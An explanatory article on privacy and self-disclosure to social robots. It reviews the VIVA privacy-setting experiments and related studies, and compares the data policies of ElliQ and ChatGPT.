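A robot gathers more and more personal information when someone talks to it for weeks, as Laban's participants did with Pepper. In a home it may also pick up arguments, phone calls and guests' conversations. Much of a companion robot's usefulness depends on collecting information. It needs a camera to recognise its owner, a microphone to hear them, and a memory to ask on Thursday about Wednesday's hospital appointment. It often needs a cloud connection too, because a company's servers can generate more natural conversation than a small computer inside the robot.

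EU data protection law does not remove this conflict. It requires companies to process no more personal data than they need, but the law firm CMS argues in *Data protection and Physical AI* that for robots working close to people, this cannot simply mean "no camera". Designers have to decide which data the robot processes, in how much detail, for how long, and whether this happens on the device or in the cloud.

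### What people lose and gain by sharing

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon distinguished four kinds of privacy. Physical privacy means that nobody sees or hears you. Social privacy means that you can be close to some people and keep others at a distance. Psychological privacy is control over your thoughts and whom you confide them to. Informational privacy is control over data about you, including data a device stores without your knowledge.

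Confiding in a robot mainly involves psychological and informational privacy. A man who decides to tell only his robot that he drinks too much is exercising psychological privacy. If the robot uploads the conversation without his knowledge, he loses informational privacy.

According to the privacy calculus, people share information when the benefits seem greater than the risks. This resembles the last stage of Omarzu's decision model, but the benefits include practical ones, such as a robot that plays music its owner likes. Stricter privacy settings should therefore make people more willing to disclose by reducing the risks. But if strict settings also make the robot less useful, people may not choose the strictest ones.

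### Two experiments on the planned robot VIVA

Eyssel's group tested both ideas with VIVA, a mobile social robot for private homes. The project ran from 2018 to 2021, according to Bielefeld University's *Lively and trustworthy social robots (VIVA)*. The university worked on it with two other universities and three companies, including the Munich firm navel robotics.

The group published two online experiments on VIVA's privacy settings in 2023. Participants saw a picture of the robot and read that it could hold simple conversations, recognise emotions and move around by itself. They also read about three ways of storing data (all on the robot, some in the cloud, or all in the cloud) and three kinds of internet connection (on request, temporary or permanent). Some functions, such as recognising people, would depend on these settings.

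In the first experiment, 128 people rated one of two versions of VIVA. The strict version stored data only on the robot and went online only on request, while the lenient version uploaded everything and was always online. In the second experiment, 98 people chose the settings themselves and 94 rated a robot with the middle settings. All the robots cost €3,000.

The researchers measured depth of disclosure by asking how intimate participants would let a conversation with VIVA become. An intimate conversation meant one about topics they would normally discuss only with people they knew well. The researchers measured breadth by asking how long participants would want the conversation to be. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

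| Average rating | Lenient | Strict | d | Preset | Chosen | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of disclosure | 2.58 | 3.71 | 0.73* | 2.96 | 3.37 | 0.30* |
| Breadth of disclosure | 2.78 | 3.37 | 0.41* | 3.17 | 3.41 | 0.15 |
| Trust | 3.38 | 3.87 | 0.39* | 3.88 | 3.84 | −0.04 |
| Liking | 3.53 | 3.65 | 0.09 | 3.55 | 3.91 | 0.26* |
| Wish to meet the robot | 3.25 | 3.49 | 0.16 | 3.40 | 3.79 | 0.27* |
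| Mixed feelings | 4.64 | 4.20 | −0.33* | 4.03 | 4.30 | 0.17 |

*An asterisk marks a significant difference in a one-sided test.*

Strict privacy settings made people willing to have a more intimate conversation with the robot, by more than one point on the scale. They also increased trust, but did not make people like the robot more. Choosing the settings had a smaller effect on the depth of conversation people were willing to have, and no detectable effect on its breadth or on trust.

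Few people chose the most protective robot. Of the 98 who could choose, 62 let VIVA upload some data to the cloud, 12 let it upload everything, and only 24 kept all data on the robot. They split almost evenly over the connection, and 36 chose a permanent one. Eyssel's group suggests that participants gave up some privacy for a more useful robot. This could also explain why choice did not increase trust, since three-quarters of those who could choose picked data storage at least as lenient as the preset.

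It is unclear whether choosing the settings made people more willing to disclose, or whether they preferred the robot because it had the settings they wanted. Researchers could test this by asking everyone for their preferences in advance, then giving some people a robot that happened to match those preferences.

### Perceived risk

Participants clearly noticed the difference between the robots, rating privacy risk at 5.08 on average for the lenient one and 3.70 for the strict one (d = 0.99). Those who perceived more risk wanted less intimate conversations. Perceived risk correlated with depth at −0.51 in the first experiment and −0.46 in the second, accounting for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation. The correlations with breadth were weaker, at −0.34 and −0.33. This fits Omarzu's prediction that risk mostly reduces how intimate a disclosure is.

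The settings explain only part of this relationship. If we hold them constant in the first experiment, the correlation between risk and depth is still about −0.42. Among people who read the same description, those who worried more about the risk were less willing to confide in the robot. This does not show that worry caused the reluctance, because someone who finds the idea of confiding in a robot absurd may rate it badly on everything.

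### How much weight the results can bear

The effect of strict settings on depth is the best-supported result. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about d = 0.37 to 1.09, and it is the only effect that would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing seven outcomes in each experiment.

The other results depend on the researchers' use of one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. This was legitimate, because they had registered their predictions in advance. But with ordinary two-sided tests, the drop in mixed feelings under strict settings would not have been significant, and neither would the increases that choice produced in liking and in the wish to meet the robot.

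We also shouldn't conclude that choice affects depth but not breadth. The second experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about d = 0.36 or larger. The estimates for depth (0.30) and breadth (0.15) are both below that and are not far apart.

Participants only imagined talking to VIVA, and the researchers measured depth and breadth with one question each. Most participants were students (87% in the first experiment and 78% in the second), and the average age was 26. Participants had also read about all the settings before they rated the robot, so people in the lenient group knew they had the least private version. A buyer who sees only one version might worry less.

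Strict settings made these participants less reluctant to discuss intimate matters with a robot, but the average participant was still not eager to do so. The average depth under these settings was 3.71, below the midpoint of the scale.

### Liking a robot is not enough

Eyssel's group expected that choosing settings might improve people's opinion of VIVA, because people tend to value things more when they have helped design them. But liking a robot more does not necessarily lead people to confide in it more.

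Strict privacy settings made people more willing to disclose information but did not make them like the robot more. In the experiment by Lacroix and colleagues, imagining that they owned the robot made people like it more but did not increase their trust or disclosure. A company that wants people to confide in its robot may therefore gain more from convincing them that their data are safe than from making the robot likable.

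### Should a robot reassure people?

In *Self-Disclosure to a Robot* (2021), the people who felt worst benefited more from talking to a robot than from writing in a diary. If privacy worries keep such people silent, strict settings could help by reassuring them. Their extra trust would be justified because the robot would protect their data better.

But participants in the first VIVA experiment responded to a description of the settings, and they would presumably have responded the same way to a false one. A company could therefore get people to disclose more by improving its privacy protection or just by making it sound better.

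Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed how much difference asking for permission can make. Two hundred people watched four videos in which a robot told a human coach about a client's private life. It inferred from the client's heart rate, movement and a calendar entry for "date night" that the client might have had "an intimate activity". In two of the videos, the robot first asked the client what it could share, and the client selected everything.

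The coach learned the same things either way, yet viewers rated the robot's handling of private information at 4.17 and 4.75 out of 7 when it had asked permission, and at 2.77 and 2.94 when it had not. They also trusted it slightly more when it had asked. When the robot did not ask, explaining its inferences in more detail had no clear effect. However, the videos also varied in whether the robot spoke up unprompted, and the experiment could not fully separate this effect from that of the explanations. It was reasonable for viewers to care about permission, which matters in its own right, but the result also shows that people can feel more private even when just as much information gets out.

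In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues found that privacy warnings from a robot did not significantly reduce disclosure overall. More than 100 people talked to a real robot, which gave the warnings to only some of them. The warnings made people more accepting of the robot, and those who received them disclosed more information of low sensitivity. Perhaps they took the warnings as a sign that the robot's makers cared about privacy.

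In an earlier study by the same group, only 6.2% of participants initially intended to share personal information with a robot, but 98% did so. This is an example of the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but disclose personal information anyway. The difference between intentions and behaviour makes ratings of an imagined robot a doubtful guide to what people will tell a real one. It does not prove that people will reveal their secrets, because someone with no general plan to share information may still answer a polite question, especially a harmless one.

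People may disclose despite their concerns because they want the benefits. Aryania and colleagues describe a survey by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux in which people worried most about how manufacturers would protect their data, but the perceived benefits of social robots outweighed these concerns. This is consistent with the privacy calculus. Aryania and colleagues also cite Martin, who argues that consumers think privacy notices protect them more than they do. On this view, people who disclose still care about privacy but have misunderstood the terms.

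Some people also assume that a machine is a safer listener than a human. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a paper about chatbots and voice assistants, calls this belief the machine heuristic, after Sundar and Kim, who found that people who held it more strongly were more likely to disclose personal information to such a system. The belief is partly right, since a chatbot won't gossip at work, but it can lead people to confuse freedom from judgment with data security. In one of Cox's own studies, people who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they didn't feel judged, and one compared it to journaling. The operator of such a chatbot can still keep a copy of the conversations.

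If warnings do little and reassurance works even when it is inaccurate, people's own caution protects them poorly, and what companies do with conversations matters a great deal.

### What happens to conversations with ElliQ and ChatGPT

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone or spend most of the day alone. It looks like a small lamp beside a touchscreen, and it starts conversations unprompted. For *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had one for about four years. "You feel like a dummy at first talking to this thing," he said, but then "it's like you have somebody living with you." He appreciates that it remembers details about him.

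The table compares the terms in Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) with those that OpenAI currently publishes for its chatbot, ChatGPT.

| | ElliQ | ChatGPT, personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | Cloud storage run by outside providers | Systems of OpenAI and its providers, in the US and elsewhere |
| **Retention** | At least six years after the customer stops using ElliQ, unless they withdraw consent | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat |
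| **Exceptions to deletion** | Legal requirements and disputes | Legal or security reasons, and chats already separated from the user's identity |
| **Human access** | Outside providers may have access; no explicit terms on staff reviewing conversations | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement |
| **Training** | Personal information may be used to develop and improve services; no explicit terms on model training | On by default; users can opt out |

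Intuition Robotics makes stronger promises to buyers than it does in its policy. On its website, it says that "ElliQ is the only one that has access to the information ElliQ collects". But its policy lets service providers access personal information where their work requires it, and lets the company disclose information in response to a court order or an emergency. The company also describes users' information as "always safe and protected", but warns in the policy that it cannot guarantee against unauthorised access.

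The website and the policy also differ on sharing information with families, who may be the people an owner least wants to know something. On the website, the company promises to share information with loved ones or caregivers only if the owner explicitly instructs ElliQ to. But the policy lets the company give relatives or close friends health information relevant to their part in the owner's care, without prior authorisation. An owner who tells ElliQ about a fall but hides it from her daughter to avoid worrying her should know about that clause.

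Assaf Gad, the company's chief strategy officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it encrypts user information, keeps identifying details separate and will never sell customers' data. Owners can ask ElliQ to forget details or ask the company to delete their data.

OpenAI warns people more bluntly, asking them not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". But according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, and opting out covers only new conversations, so someone who opts out after confiding in ChatGPT for a year does not withdraw that year's conversations from training.

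ChatGPT also has temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and are not used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also allows the company to use past chats to personalise advertisements for users on its free and cheapest plans who consent. It does not share the conversations themselves with advertisers.

### Which findings probably apply to these products

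The link between perceived risk and depth of self-disclosure is the most likely to carry over. It was about equally strong in both VIVA experiments, and it doesn't depend on a robot's body. People who think that OpenAI's staff might read their chats will probably avoid some subjects. But the risk can only affect what people say if they think about it at the time, and someone who has talked to ElliQ every morning for four years may no longer do so.

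The effect of strict settings is harder to apply to these products, because neither offers an equivalent of the strict VIVA. ElliQ needs Wi-Fi, and its maker, Intuition Robotics, stores its data in the cloud. Other home robots come closer to the partial upload that most participants preferred when they could choose. Energize Lab's robot, for example, keeps its owner's facial recognition data on the device but sends voice recordings to partners such as Alibaba Cloud, which delete them after processing. The first VIVA experiment suggests that people would tell a fully local robot more intimate things if they believed it was local.

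The benefit of choice seems less likely to carry over. Participants in the second experiment had to choose before they rated the robot, whereas someone can use ChatGPT for years without opening the data controls. Eyssel's group suggests making owners go through the privacy settings when they first start a robot. It also suggests that a robot might tighten its settings automatically, for instance when guests arrive, but should never loosen them unless told to.

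The average ratings probably apply least to ElliQ's owners, who are decades older than the VIVA participants and live with the robot. According to company figures in *ElliQ expands into proactive care with new AI health agent*, 83% of users are in the highest category of trust, and more than 90% describe their relationship with ElliQ in terms usually reserved for people such as a spouse or close friend. The company benefits from favorable figures, and people who dislike the robot can return it, so the remaining users are bound to be more positive. But if the figures are even roughly right, these owners may confide far more in ElliQ than students said they would tell VIVA.

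Older adults also need a way to understand what they are agreeing to. The University of Göttingen is running a project until 2028 to inform them about a robot's data practices and help them make privacy decisions. The researchers plan to measure participants' concerns, their confidence in making those decisions and their acceptance of the robot. Recording what participants then tell the robot would also be useful, because the warning experiment showed that acceptance can rise while disclosure stays much the same.
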